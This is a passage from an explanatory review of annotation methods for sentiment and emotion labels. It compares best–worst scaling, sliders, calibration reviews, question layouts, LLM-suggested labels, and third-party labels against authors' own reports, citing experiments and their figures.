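Comparing reviews within a set does not remove a bias that changes their order. If Eli takes every mention of price as a complaint, a mildly favourable review that mentions price may become the most negative in its set. Comparison does not remove errors that annotators share, either. If the hotel review about the fire alarm is in a set with three lukewarm ones, every annotator who skims for "wonderful" will choose it as the most positive. Both halves of the crowd would make the same choice, so the mistake would not lower the split-half reliability and might raise it.

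Kiritchenko and Mohammad acknowledge that the true intensities are unknown, but argue that if repeated independent annotations produce similar scores, one can be confident that the scores capture those intensities. The experiment can't support that conclusion, because people who share a misreading also give similar scores.

Hollis and Westbury collected best–worst judgements of 1,040 words on four properties, including pleasantness, and checked how well the scores predicted other data, such as how quickly people recognise a word. Best–worst scores usually predicted these data better than ratings or numerical estimates did, and needed fewer judgements. Hollis and Westbury chose the scoring formula that best matched the recognition times, which slightly favours best–worst scaling, though the formulas differed very little. They also suspect that the methods may measure somewhat different things.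 Predicting recognition times is also very different from measuring the attitude in a review.

### What comparisons cost, and where neutral lies

With about three annotations per term, best–worst scaling was as reliable as the rating scale with ten, if each judgement of four items counts as one annotation. But each judgement takes longer than a rating, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure the effort involved. Han, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Baby Bear*, cite an earlier estimate that best–worst scaling takes about 4.5 times as long as assigning categories. If the same ratio applied to each judgement here, three judgements would take as long as 13.5 ratings, and best–worst scaling would save no time.

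Comparing two items at a time may be quicker than rating each one. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), annotators who judged which of two captions fitted its image better worked faster and agreed more with each other than those who rated captions directly. Comparing every pair becomes expensive in a large collection because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items. Having language models do the comparing saves money, as in *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025). With each text in eight sets of four, 1,000 texts require 2,000 sets.

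A more serious limitation of best–worst scores for sentiment is that they are relative. *Threshold Determination Using Extensions of Best-Worst Scaling* describes the problem in marketing, where a company that ranks its slogans this way will not know whether any of them is acceptable. Similarly, a project that compared only glowing reviews would still give some of them negative scores. A score of zero means that annotators chose an item as most positive and most negative equally often, so the item may not be neutral.

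Converting the scores to an ordinary scale does not solve the problem. In *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), annotators made 718 best–worst comparisons of sentences containing praise, and the researchers mapped the results onto a scale from 1 to 7 to check a language model's ratings. The spacing and ends of such a scale depend on which sentences were in the collection, so a model could rank every sentence correctly and still appear wrong by a point or more. To turn best–worst scores into positive, neutral and negative labels, a project also needs some absolute judgements, perhaps annotators' labels for a few items near the middle.

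#### A slider as the cheaper alternative

Han, Yu and colleagues started from best–worst scaling and eventually recommended a slider. They first developed a version that sorts items in repeated rounds. Annotators compare each item with a provisional best and worst, which divides the collection into an upper, a middle and a lower group, and the process repeats within each group. Three rounds yield 27 ordered groups. The method ranked Amazon reviews well, but the researchers judged it too expensive for large collections.

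They then tested six cheaper layouts on 100 reviews, with ten ratings per review in each layout. Depending on the layout, annotators chose one of seven options, moved a slider, or clicked on a blank line. In three layouts, they answered a single question covering the whole range from negative to positive, and in the other three they rated positive and negative feelings separately. The researchers compared the results with the reviewers' own star ratings.

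| Layout | Reliability of a single rating | Correlation with stars |
|---|---|---|
| One question, seven options | 0.74 | 0.881 |
| One question, slider | 0.74 | 0.881 |
| One question, blank line | 0.64 | 0.877 |
| Two questions, options | 0.60 | 0.828 |
| Two questions, slider | 0.65 | 0.872 |
| Two questions, blank line | 0.65 | 0.879 |

The reliability figure is the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in single ratings that comes from real differences between reviews. The blank line is clearly less reliable than the slider by this measure, but its correlation with the stars is almost the same, probably because most random errors cancel out over ten ratings. The choice between these layouts therefore matters more for a project that can collect only one rating per text than for one that collects ten.

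### The first reviews an annotator reads

New annotators have little sense of what a typical review looks like, so they judge each review against the few they have already read. Psychologists call this effect of an early reference point on later judgements anchoring. Toker, Sarne and Schler (2024), in *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, studied it with 1,640 online annotators in 17 treatments, which differed in the choice or order of reviews. The annotators scored food or hotel reviews from 1 to 5, one at a time, and could not change earlier scores.

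Annotators who began with very positive reviews gave lower scores overall, and those who began with very negative ones gave higher scores. An ordinary favourable review apparently looks mediocre after several very positive ones. When annotators had no preparation and saw the reviews in random order, their error was 19% larger on the first five reviews than on the last five, and it was still falling after 15 reviews.

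Toker and colleagues measured error against a reference score for each review, which was the average score from at least 123 other annotators who saw the reviews in random order. Because the order was random, anchoring raised some annotators' scores and lowered others', so averaging should remove most of its effect. If everyone had seen the same opening reviews, anchoring would have shifted all their scores in the same direction, and averaging would not have removed the shift.

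#### Choosing calibration reviews

The proposed remedy is a short warm-up. Annotators first score three calibration reviews, which the project then discards. To choose them, the researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict from an annotator's first three reviews whether that person's later error would be high or low. It was right 61% of the time, not much better than a coin toss, but it suggested some rules:

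- The first review should be neither extremely positive nor extremely negative.
- The second should be extremely negative.
- The third should have a reference score of around 3.
- Annotators should largely agree about the second and third.

A new experiment tested calibration with three reviews chosen by these rules. On the 15 food reviews that followed, mean absolute error was 0.58 without calibration, 0.54 after three random reviews and 0.47 after the chosen ones. The chosen reviews also reduced the error from 0.44 to 0.34 on a second set of food reviews and from 0.21 to 0.16 on hotel reviews.

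Annotators had to give whole numbers while the reference scores were averages, so even a perfect annotator would have some error. Toker and colleagues say they report only the error above that minimum. The hotel results make sense only if this is so, since they are below the stated minimum of 0.25. If the same is true of the first food set, where the minimum was about 0.19, total error fell from about 0.77 to 0.66, a reduction of 14%, compared with the 19% that the paper gives. The advantage over random reviews was also measured with only one chosen set of three reviews, so it may be partly due to those particular reviews.

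#### Why a crowd average cannot expose a shared error

The reference score includes any mistake that most annotators make, such as skimming the fire alarm review for "wonderful". An annotator who also skims it then has almost no measured error, while one who reads it carefully appears to be wrong. If calibration made annotators more like the crowd, measured error would fall even if the crowd was wrong.

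Toker and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the truth as the whole population's average score. But they asked annotators how the reviewer felt about the product. If the reviewer's attitude is the target, the crowd average is only an estimate of it. The researchers had the reviewers' star ratings and used them to select a balanced mix of reviews. Comparing the calibrated scores with those ratings would have shown whether the warm-up also brought annotators closer to the reviewers.

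### Layout and wording

The arrangement of questions on the screen can change the labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 crowd workers to five versions of one task. The workers judged whether tweets contained offensive language and whether they contained hate speech. All five versions used the same 3,000 tweets and the same definitions, and each tweet received three labels per version.

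They then trained a separate set of BERT models on each version's labels and tested all of them on labels pooled from the five versions. Accuracy in the table is the average of the accuracy on tweets with the label and the accuracy on tweets without it.

| Version | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
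| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| All tweets for offensive, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

The single screen, which the researchers suspect is the most common design, produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Workers may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing the two categories together may have made them distinguish between them too sharply. When workers went through all the tweets twice, each category received fewer labels in the second pass than in the first. Fatigue could explain this, but the experiment did not test for it.

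The effect on the trained models was smaller. Accuracy varied by about three points for offensive language and two for hate speech, and no version was clearly best. Models did not do better on test labels from their own version than on labels from the others. But every model for offensive language tended to score lower on labels from the fourth version than on those from the fifth, so part of a model's apparent weakness comes from the layout used to build its test.

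Without a correct answer for each tweet, nobody can say which layout produced the best labels. Kern and colleagues therefore suggest using several layouts within a project. Each layout would still affect its labels, but the effects would partly cancel out.

#### The same test on language models

Using a language model as the annotator does not avoid the problem. For *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven models, including GPT-5.4, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3. The researchers asked about offensive language and hate speech together, in either order, or separately. They sent tweets singly or in batches of six, with or without a request for a confidence score. They ran each of the 12 resulting designs three times with every model.

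The models labelled tweets consistently when the design stayed the same, with a median kappa of 0.91 across three runs. Median agreement between the same model's labels under two different designs was lower, at 0.76, and median agreement with the human majority label was 0.54. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the design.

Sending tweets in batches lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average, but it raised the share labelled hate speech in three models and lowered it in four. Asking the models for their confidence was meant to measure uncertainty about the labels, but it also changed them, raising the share labelled offensive by 2.3 points.

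A larger sample would not help much, because most of the uncertainty comes from variation between runs, designs and models. For the share of offensive tweets, the usual margin of error from sampling 3,000 tweets is 1.5 points. When Reiter and colleagues included the other variation, the margin rose to 12.8 points. For hate speech, it rose from 1.7 to 17.7 points.

Among designs that did not ask for confidence, the share of tweets that models labelled offensive had a standard deviation of 4.6 points, compared with 3.3 for people across the five versions tested by Kern and colleagues. For hate speech, the figures were 5.1 and 2.7. This comparison is rough because the designs were not identical. The direction of the effects is more telling, since asking both questions together lowered the share that people labelled offensive by 6.0 points but raised the models' share by 2.7. A pilot study with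 people therefore cannot show how a prompt will affect a model.

Reiter and colleagues also conclude that a model's stated confidence can't replace a test of several designs. Their figures support stated confidence slightly more than this conclusion suggests. On average, it was within five or six percentage points of the rate of agreement with another design, but it was off by 16 to 22 points for agreement with an individual human. Good average calibration still doesn't identify which labels would change under another design, and stated confidence fell when the tweets came in batches.

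The experiment kept the wording of the definitions fixed and did not include Claude or Gemini models. Wording can also matter. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested adding an irrelevant endorsement, such as "Elon Musk backs this model", to a prompt about business models. Famous names shifted the annotations by 12 to 13 percentage points. A well-known brand in a hotel review might influence a sentiment label in the same way, though this second experiment did not cover reviews.

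### Guidelines and whose reading they ask for

When annotators might interpret a text differently, a project can give them a rule to follow or record their different interpretations. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive. They argue that most projects choose neither, and so end up with labels that neither follow one standard consistently nor represent a range of views.

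In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups and had each group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

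The third group's results show that asking for an objective judgement does not reduce disagreement if the criteria are vague. Its members disagreed as much as people giving their personal opinion, and the tweets that caused disagreement did not differ systematically between the two groups. By analogy, a sentiment project that tells annotators to "label the sentiment of the text" and adds a one-line definition may be unintentionally collecting personal reactions.

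The high kappa in the second group shows only that people can apply a common rule. If the rule were wrong, they would share the same error instead of making scattered ones. But outsiders can read written rules and object to them. Röttger and colleagues also accept that no guidelines cover every case, and that annotators' own biases can persist even where the guidance is explicit.

The descriptive approach is expensive because it needs many annotators. A handful cannot represent a population, and one study that Röttger and colleagues cite used 641 people to label 15 texts. Disagreement is also harder to interpret. Under strict guidelines, it means that someone made a mistake or that the rules need work. When a project asks for personal views, it can be a real difference of opinion or a careless click, and kappa does not distinguish the two.

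#### Asking annotators to think of someone else

A project can also ask annotators to imagine how another person would interpret the text. Kwon, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling in Their Shoes*, tried this with sexist material, which crowd workers and experts often label differently. Annotators prompted to consider perspectives beyond their own were 8 to 20 percentage points closer to the expert consensus than those who were not. Language models fine-tuned on the prompted annotators' labels agreed with the experts about 16% more.

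Without the prompt, the gap between crowd and experts persisted even with many annotators. Random errors would have averaged out, so the crowd must have shared a tendency to read the material differently from the experts. If the expert consensus is the target, the prompt reduced a shared error, which few other designs do. Experts can share mistakes too, but Kwon and colleagues report that the result held when they allowed for possible expert bias.

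In sentiment annotation, such a prompt can also change what the labels are meant to capture, from the annotator's own reaction to the average reader's. Asking annotators to picture the reviewer instead would target the reviewer's attitude, as far as the review reveals it.

### Showing annotators a language model's answer

Many projects now have a language model label the texts first and then ask people to check the labels. This seems to combine machine speed with human judgement, but the suggested label may anchor that judgement.

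In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) compared unaided annotation with annotation assisted by GPT-4, using 410 annotators and excerpts from community conversations. The main experiment used 200 excerpts from discussions of health and vaccination in New York. Annotators chose from 20 labels for themes such as mistrust or the influence of family, and five people labelled each excerpt. One group worked unaided. The others saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the screen.

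Majority votes among annotators who worked without suggestions included 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned, compared with between 81% and 87% among annotators who saw its suggestions. Some of these changes would alter a study's conclusions. For example, annotators without suggestions found four excerpts in which people said they based vaccine decisions on data, while those who saw GPT-4's labels as text found 19.

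When Schroeder and colleagues used the unaided labels as the gold standard, GPT-4 had an average F1 score of 0.47. The same answers scored 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. In a similar test, Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. A developer who built a test set from such assisted labels would greatly overestimate the model's agreement with independent human judgement.

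Agreement between annotators also rose, because they had all seen the same suggestions. All five annotators chose 38% of GPT-4's labels when those labels were highlighted, compared with 8% when they worked unaided. They also felt more confident with the suggestions. The experiment had no independent standard of correctness, so it doesn't show whether the suggestions made the labels better or worse. It would be a mistake to test any model on labels that its own suggestions had influenced, even a newer model that makes better suggestions than GPT-4.

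#### Whether people catch the mistakes

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task with definite answers, asking 2,784 participants to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like misread digits and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of the errors that took an understanding of the task's rules to spot.

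Most wrong sentiment labels are probably more like the last kind, because a reviewer can't find a misread joke by comparing two numbers. If so, reviewing a model's labels will remove obvious blunders but leave many of the plausible mistakes.

Beck and colleagues also required half the participants to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and this extra work made them reject fewer. These participants missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for the best performers had no clear effect. Participants who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it, mainly because they overlooked fewer errors.

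Three wrong suggestions at the start did not make people more careful later. This seems to conflict with the strong effect of early reviews in the experiment by Toker and colleagues, but the tasks differ. Scores from 1 to 5 depend on an annotator's sense of what is ordinary, which the first reviews help to set, whereas a figure in a table is right or wrong regardless of what came before it.

Explanations can make a suggestion more persuasive without making it more accurate. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had 124 people judge whether news articles leaned left, right or centre, before and after seeing GPT-4's label and explanation. Participants became more confident whether or not the label was reliable. The odds of changing an answer were about three times as high with a detailed explanation as with a brief one.

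#### When suggestions save time

The evidence on speed is mixed. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, annotators spent 54 seconds on each excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4. They may have spent some of the extra time answering a question about how useful the suggestions were. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025) found that 18 annotators took 23% less time to mark events in videos when they had AI assistance. The annotators also became more consistent with each other, although the overall variety of labels changed only slightly.

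Only one test involved sentiment, and it was very small. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels for 40 pieces of text, then worked without seeing the labels. Agreement was between 70% and 80% with the labels visible. Without them, agreement was slightly lower and the work took about 50% longer. The researchers decided to keep the suggestions for the next 160 texts. That is defensible if people and the model nearly always agree anyway, because a suggestion can only mislead someone who would otherwise have answered differently. However, two annotators and 40 texts are too few to establish that level of agreement.

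Researchers can gain some of the speed without the inflated scores by showing annotators the model's suggestions only for the training texts. The training labels would still contain mistakes that annotators accepted from the model, but test labels made without suggestions could help researchers notice them.

### Which errors each design reduces

The designs affect different parts of label noise, and several remove one kind of error while leaving or adding another.

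| Design | Random slips | Annotator bias | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best–worst scaling | Reduces their effect, by using each item in several comparisons | Removes offsets and stretching of the scale, but not biases that change the order | Keeps it |
| Calibration reviews | Little direct evidence | Reduces shifts caused by the first reviews | Keeps misreadings that the crowd shares |
| Random order and mixed layouts | No reduction | No reduction in one person's labels | Turns some shifts common to all annotators into differences that averaging can reduce |
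| Detailed guidelines | Little direct evidence | Reduces differences in interpretation | Removes it where the rules correct a common mistake, adds it where the rules are wrong |
| Prompts to take another perspective | Little direct evidence | May reduce reliance on personal reactions | Reduced the crowd's distance from experts on sexist material |
| Suggestions from a language model | Can prevent some | Reduces it by drawing annotators towards the same answer | Adds the model's mistakes where people accept them |

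## Comparisons between annotators' labels and authors' own reports

Finding mistakes that annotators share requires information beyond their labels. When the labels are meant to capture the author's attitude, the author is the obvious source. Several research teams have collected labels from authors and compared them with third-party labels, which come from people or models that only read the text.

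### Film reviews and their authors' ratings

Borgholt and colleagues used IMDB reviews whose authors had rated the film from 1 to 10. They dropped reviews that mentioned the rating, then asked crowd workers and trained annotators to infer it from the text. On the 317 reviews that both groups labelled, the mean rating from five crowd workers differed from the author's by 0.96 points on average, as did the mean rating from three trained annotators. About 80% of the mean ratings were within one point of the author's, and slightly more than 5% were more than two points off. Individual ratings were less accurate, with an average error of 1.15 points for crowd workers and 1.05 for trained annotators. A few crowd ratings were nine points off, the largest error the scale allows.

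The two groups' labels differed from each other by 0.71 on average, less than either group's labels differed from the authors' own reports. The mean squared difference was about 1.7 between each group and the authors, and about 1.0 between the groups. If the groups' separate errors were unrelated, each group would account for half of that 1.0, so roughly 1.2 of the 1.7 would be error they shared. Hiring more annotators would then reduce the root-mean-square error from 1.3 points to about 1.1, but no further.

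The errors that readers share are not necessarily their fault. Borgholt and colleagues cite three obstacles that Pang and Lee described in 2005: readers don't know how a given author uses the scale, authors are inconsistent, and some ratings have no support in the text. Only the last is purely a matter of missing information. Authors' inconsistency adds random error to their ratings, since an author might give the same film a 7 on Monday and an 8 on Tuesday. Nobody asked these authors to rate their films again, so this error was not measured.

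#### Why annotators avoided the extremes

Authors often gave the lowest and highest ratings. Crowd workers rarely did, and trained annotators did so less than the authors. Borgholt and colleagues suggest that annotators were avoiding risk. Suppose an annotator reads a glowing review and believes that the author's rating was one of the following:

| Possible rating | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
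| Probability | 5% | 10% | 20% | 25% | 40% |

The most likely rating is 10, but a guess of 10 has a 15% chance of being more than two points off, while a guess of 8 has no such risk. Crowd workers had good reason to care about this risk, because the project mixed in test reviews, counted answers within two points of the author's rating as correct, and removed workers who scored below 70%.

Trained annotators did not face this rule, but anyone who wants a small average error should also choose 9 over 10. With these probabilities, a guess of 10 misses by 1.15 points on average and a guess of 9 by 0.95. Averaging several people's ratings also makes a score of 10 less likely, since the mean is 10 only if everyone gives a 10. The experiment did not test the risk-aversion account directly, but paying some annotators only for exact matches would.

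### Direction and strength

Readers of social media posts also tend to underestimate how strongly the writer feels. Suzuki, Miyauchi and colleagues (2022), in *A Japanese Dataset for Subjective and Objective Sentiment Polarity Classification*, had 60 people label 35,000 of their own past posts on a five-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive. Three readers then labelled every post with the sentiment they thought the writer had felt. The readers' average matched only 23% of the writers' "strongly positive" labels and 20% of their "strongly negative" labels. It had the opposite sign in only 4% to 9% of the posts that writers had labelled positive or negative.

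Much of this mildness comes from averaging. Writers used the two extreme labels for 25% of posts, while the average of the three readers' labels was extreme for 11%. But one of the readers chose an extreme label for 49% of posts. Not all annotators avoid the ends of the scale, so a project that needs accurate ratings of sentiment strength should check each annotator individually.

Writers and readers also scored eight emotions in each post. The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

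| What the label records | Agreement between two readers | Agreement between a reader and the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.53–0.69 | 0.49–0.61 |
| Joy | 0.58–0.66 | 0.48–0.59 |
| Sadness | 0.47–0.59 | 0.31–0.48 |
| Anger | 0.61–0.64 | 0.27–0.31 |
| Trust | 0.21–0.23 | 0.11–0.14 |

Readers agreed with the writer about sentiment almost as well as they agreed with each other. They agreed with each other about anger better than about most emotions, but often disagreed with the writer about it. For example, the writer of the post "My umbrella was stolen!!" reported mainly disgust, while two of the three readers saw anger and no disgust. A project that checked only inter-annotator agreement would count anger among its best labels. *WRIME*, the earlier dataset of 17,000 posts that Suzuki and colleagues extended, also identifies anger and trust as emotions that readers miss.

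### Naming the author's emotions

In most of these comparisons, agreement falls when the labels are more detailed. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues asked 123 US social media users to upload posts they had written in the past year. For each of 729 posts, the author ticked every emotion it expressed from a list of 27, or chose "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post from the same list. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the author in at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same task.

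The table compares each group's labels with the authors'. Precision is the share of the group's chosen emotions that the author also chose, recall is the share of the author's chosen emotions that the group also chose, and F1 combines the two. All figures are averages across emotions.

| Annotators | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People like the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
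| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Kappa between third-party and author labels ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. Confusion between similar emotions, such as joy and excitement, explains part of the disagreement. When Li and colleagues merged the list into seven broad groups, F1 rose but stayed well below 1, at 0.47 for people like the author, 0.45 for people unlike the author and 0.54 for the models.

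The models matched the authors' own labels better than the human annotators did because of higher recall, not higher precision. They tended to select more emotions per post, which raises recall. Current models are stronger than these five, but they would still be limited by the information in the posts. For example, one author wrote "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove." and selected love, excitement and optimism, but nothing in the post distinguishes optimism from, say, pride. Many of the other poorly matched posts were replies from Reddit discussions, and annotators hadn't seen the rest of the conversation.

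Matching annotators to authors had a real but small effect. Individual annotators had an average F1 of 0.30 on posts by people like themselves and 0.28 on posts by others. The benefit was mainly in recall, which was 0.39 on posts by similar people and 0.35 on the rest. The sample was too small to show whether age, gender or race mattered most. Telling the language models the author's age, gender and race changed their answers slightly, but their median F1 stayed at 0.40.

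The gap also appears outside social media. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a collection of customer-service chats, Krippendorff's alpha between the participants' own emotion labels and the annotators' averaged 0.21.

#### Hiding the author's own word

Some authors state their feelings in the text, which lets researchers collect author labels without asking anyone. Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Fluent but Unfeeling*, found about 33,700 Reddit posts with phrases such as "I feel afraid", hid the emotion word and asked 14 language models to restore it. The posts contained 251 different emotion words. GPT-4o did best, giving the exact word 31% of the time without examples and 36% when the prompt included four similar posts. Exact matching counts "thankful" as wrong if the author wrote "grateful", so the researchers also used a more lenient measure. It gave credit when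 the two words had the same associations with eight basic emotions and with positive and negative sentiment, and GPT-4o's best score on it was 44%.

Longer excerpts did not improve GPT-4o's accuracy. On a sample of 1,000 posts, it restored 34.8% of the missing words when given an excerpt of about 350 words and 34.6% when given the full post, which was about 1,000 words longer. Like the readers of Japanese posts, it sometimes chose words that were too mild. GPT-4o and the other two large models that the researchers examined often wrote "angry" where the author had written "furious", or "afraid" instead of "terrified".

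How well others can infer a person's feelings may depend on how much the subject matters to that person. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026), a language model scored how personally significant each passage of recorded speech was to the speaker. A set of models, most of them trained on observers' labels, predicted how positive speakers had said they felt. On unscripted monologues, agreement with the speakers' reports was about 0.3 overall, where 1 is a perfect match. The best model reached 0.8 on the most significant passages, while agreement was close to zero on the least significant. The 0.8 figure deserves some caution because the same model had assigned the significance scores, but two models not used for the scoring did not do significantly worse on those passages.

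### Asking chatbot users as they type

Asking authors at the moment of writing avoids relying on their memory. In *Authors Should Label Their Own Documents*, Ma, Johnson and colleagues (2025) did this with users of a commercial chatbot. After some messages, users saw a pop-up question, such as "How do you feel about starting your online business?", with four possible answers. The comparison used 1,962 of these questions, answered by 327 users. Three annotators of each kind then read the conversation and guessed the user's answer, but the experts did this for a sample of only 300 questions.

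| Annotators | Matched the user | Agreement with each other (kappa) | Matched the user when all three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 42.8% | 0.36 | 50.5% |
| Experts | 42.3% | 0.12 | 63.0% |
| Crowd workers | 33.2% | 0.07 | 37.4% |

Random guessing would match the user 25% of the time. The models agreed with each other far more than the experts did, but they were no better at matching the user. Even when all three models gave the same answer, it was wrong about half the time. Unanimous experts did better, but they were unanimous on only 46 questions. The three were small or medium-sized open models, so these figures do not show how well the best current models would do.

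There are good reasons not to treat these figures as a general measure of how well people understand each other. A language model wrote the four options, which were all meant to be plausible. For the online business question they were "Excited and motivated", "Nervous about the risks", "Unsure where to begin" and "Determined to succeed". Someone starting a business could be all four, and the user's message, "How to start an online business", gives no reason to choose one over the others. The wider system was also designed to ask questions that would provide new information, rather than ones a reader could easily answer from the message, which partly explains the low match. The crowd workers were probably careless too, since they took about 18 seconds per question, too little time to read most of the conversations.

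The three lead authors work for Echo Group, which runs the chatbot and supplies the labelling service that the paper recommends, so the paper's test of the quality of users' answers deserves a close look. A language model predicted a user's answer to one question after seeing five other questions that the user had answered. Sometimes it also saw the user's own answers to those five, and sometimes an annotator's guesses. The largest model's predictions were right 46.9% of the time with the user's own answers and between 40.8% and 43.6% of the time with the guesses.

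Ma and colleagues rightly conclude that the users' labels are the most consistent and predictive, but part of this advantage could come from habit. Someone who always clicks the most cheerful option would be easy to predict from earlier clicks, whatever they felt. The test therefore measures the labels' reliability better than their validity.

### Authors whom annotators misread more often

Author labels can also show whether annotators misread some groups of writers more than others. In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) used 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a site where people tag each post with their mood. They compared these tags with the output of word lists, trained classifiers and open language models. Every type of tool made more errors on men's posts than on women's.

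To test whether human annotators had the same difficulty, they used an existing set of 1,001 short descriptions of emotional events. Each writer had described an event connected with a given emotion, and five annotators had tried to identify the emotion after researchers removed the word for it. Individual annotators were wrong about 27.8% of the labels for men's descriptions and 23.6% for women's. A majority vote reduced the error to 23.4% for men and 18.2% for women, but it didn't narrow the gap between them.

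Such a gap can distort comparisons between groups. Suppose a classifier misses 30% of sad posts by women and 40% of sad posts by men. If the women and men are equally sad, the classifier will detect sadness in the women's posts 0.70 / 0.60 = 1.17 times as often, an apparent difference of 17%. Smirnov and colleagues calculated this apparent difference for each combination of model and mood, and it exceeded 10% in almost half of them. A test set labelled by third parties could hide the problem, because the annotators and the classifier would tend to miss the same posts.

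The cause of annotators' errors on men's posts is still unclear. Annotators may misread the way men write, in which case better training could help. Men may also put less of what they feel into the text, in which case no annotator could recover it. Some of the measured error must also come from the tags, which describe the writer's mood and not the post, so a lonely person's cheerful message to someone else can be tagged as lonely.

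### Which labels make better training data

Borgholt and colleagues trained a simple model based on word counts to predict authors' ratings of new reviews, and found that it did slightly better when trained on the crowd's averaged ratings than on authors' own ratings. Its average error was 1.60 points with the crowd's ratings and 1.66 with the authors'. Always guessing the authors' average rating would have given an average error of 2.15.

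The difference is small, but it has a plausible explanation. An author's rating depends partly on things that the review doesn't reveal. The hotel guest who joked about the fire alarm gave four stars, and a model trained on this label learns to associate being woken at three, four and five in the morning with a mildly positive rating, although most guests who complain about alarms mean it. Annotators label the review according to what such words usually mean, which is also the best available guess about what the next author who uses them will mean. The part of a rating that the text doesn't reveal is therefore noise for the model, even if the rating is accurate.

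The annotators' labels had another advantage. Each was an average of five ratings, which reduced random error, while each review had only one rating from its author. A fairer way to compare the two sources would be to train one model on authors' ratings and another on one annotator's rating per review.

If this explanation is right, authors' labels should become the better choice as a collection grows, because the unexplained part of their ratings should average out in training, while a misreading that annotators share would remain. Suzuki and colleagues had far more data, with 30,000 training posts, and still found that readers' labels worked better for predicting writers' labels. But those posts came from only 40 writers, and the test posts came from ten others. A model trained on the writers' labels could learn how those 40 people used the scale, which would help little in predicting the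 labels of ten different people. Adding more writers might solve that problem, but adding more posts from the same 40 would not.

In *Understanding Annotator Perception*, Yeo and Jaidka (2025) had two readers rate each of 1,400 accounts of expensive purchases, whose writers had reported their own feelings and intentions. Models trained on the readers' ratings were 6 to 11 percentage points less accurate at predicting what the writers intended to do than earlier models trained on the writers' own ratings.

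| Texts | What the model predicts | Trained on authors' labels | Trained on readers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,629 film reviews | Author's rating, 1 to 10 | Error of 1.66 | Error of 1.60 |
| 35,000 Japanese posts | Writer's sentiment, five levels | Error of 0.78 | Error of 0.69 |
| 1,400 accounts of purchases | Whether the writer would recommend the purchase | 72–74% correct | 63–64% correct |

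The texts may explain the difference. The purchase accounts followed detailed prompts about what the writers had felt and why, so they probably revealed more than an ordinary review, which leaves less noise in the writers' labels. The readers' labels were also less reliable, with only two crowd ratings for each account. Readers' labels are likely to help when the text reveals little or when there are few authors or many readers, and to hurt when the text reveals a lot and the readers are careless.

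Developers who train a model on readers' labels may still need to test it against writers' own labels. The model that Suzuki and colleagues trained on readers' labels matched the readers' labels on 61.5% of the test posts but the writers' on only 43.6%. A developer who wanted to know what writers felt but tested the model only against readers' labels would overestimate its accuracy by about 18 percentage points.

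It is less clear whether developers should adapt the model or prompt to the source of the labels. *The Role of Emotions* (Meinert, Basile and Koufakou, 2026) tested different models and prompts on datasets labelled by speakers and datasets labelled by observers, and found mixed evidence that matching them to the source of the labels improved accuracy.

### The case for and against author labels

The argument for author labels is that they remove incorrect inferences about the author as a source of error (*Donate or Create?*, 2025). The objections are that other errors remain and that the author is sometimes the wrong person to ask.

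#### Do authors know what they feel?

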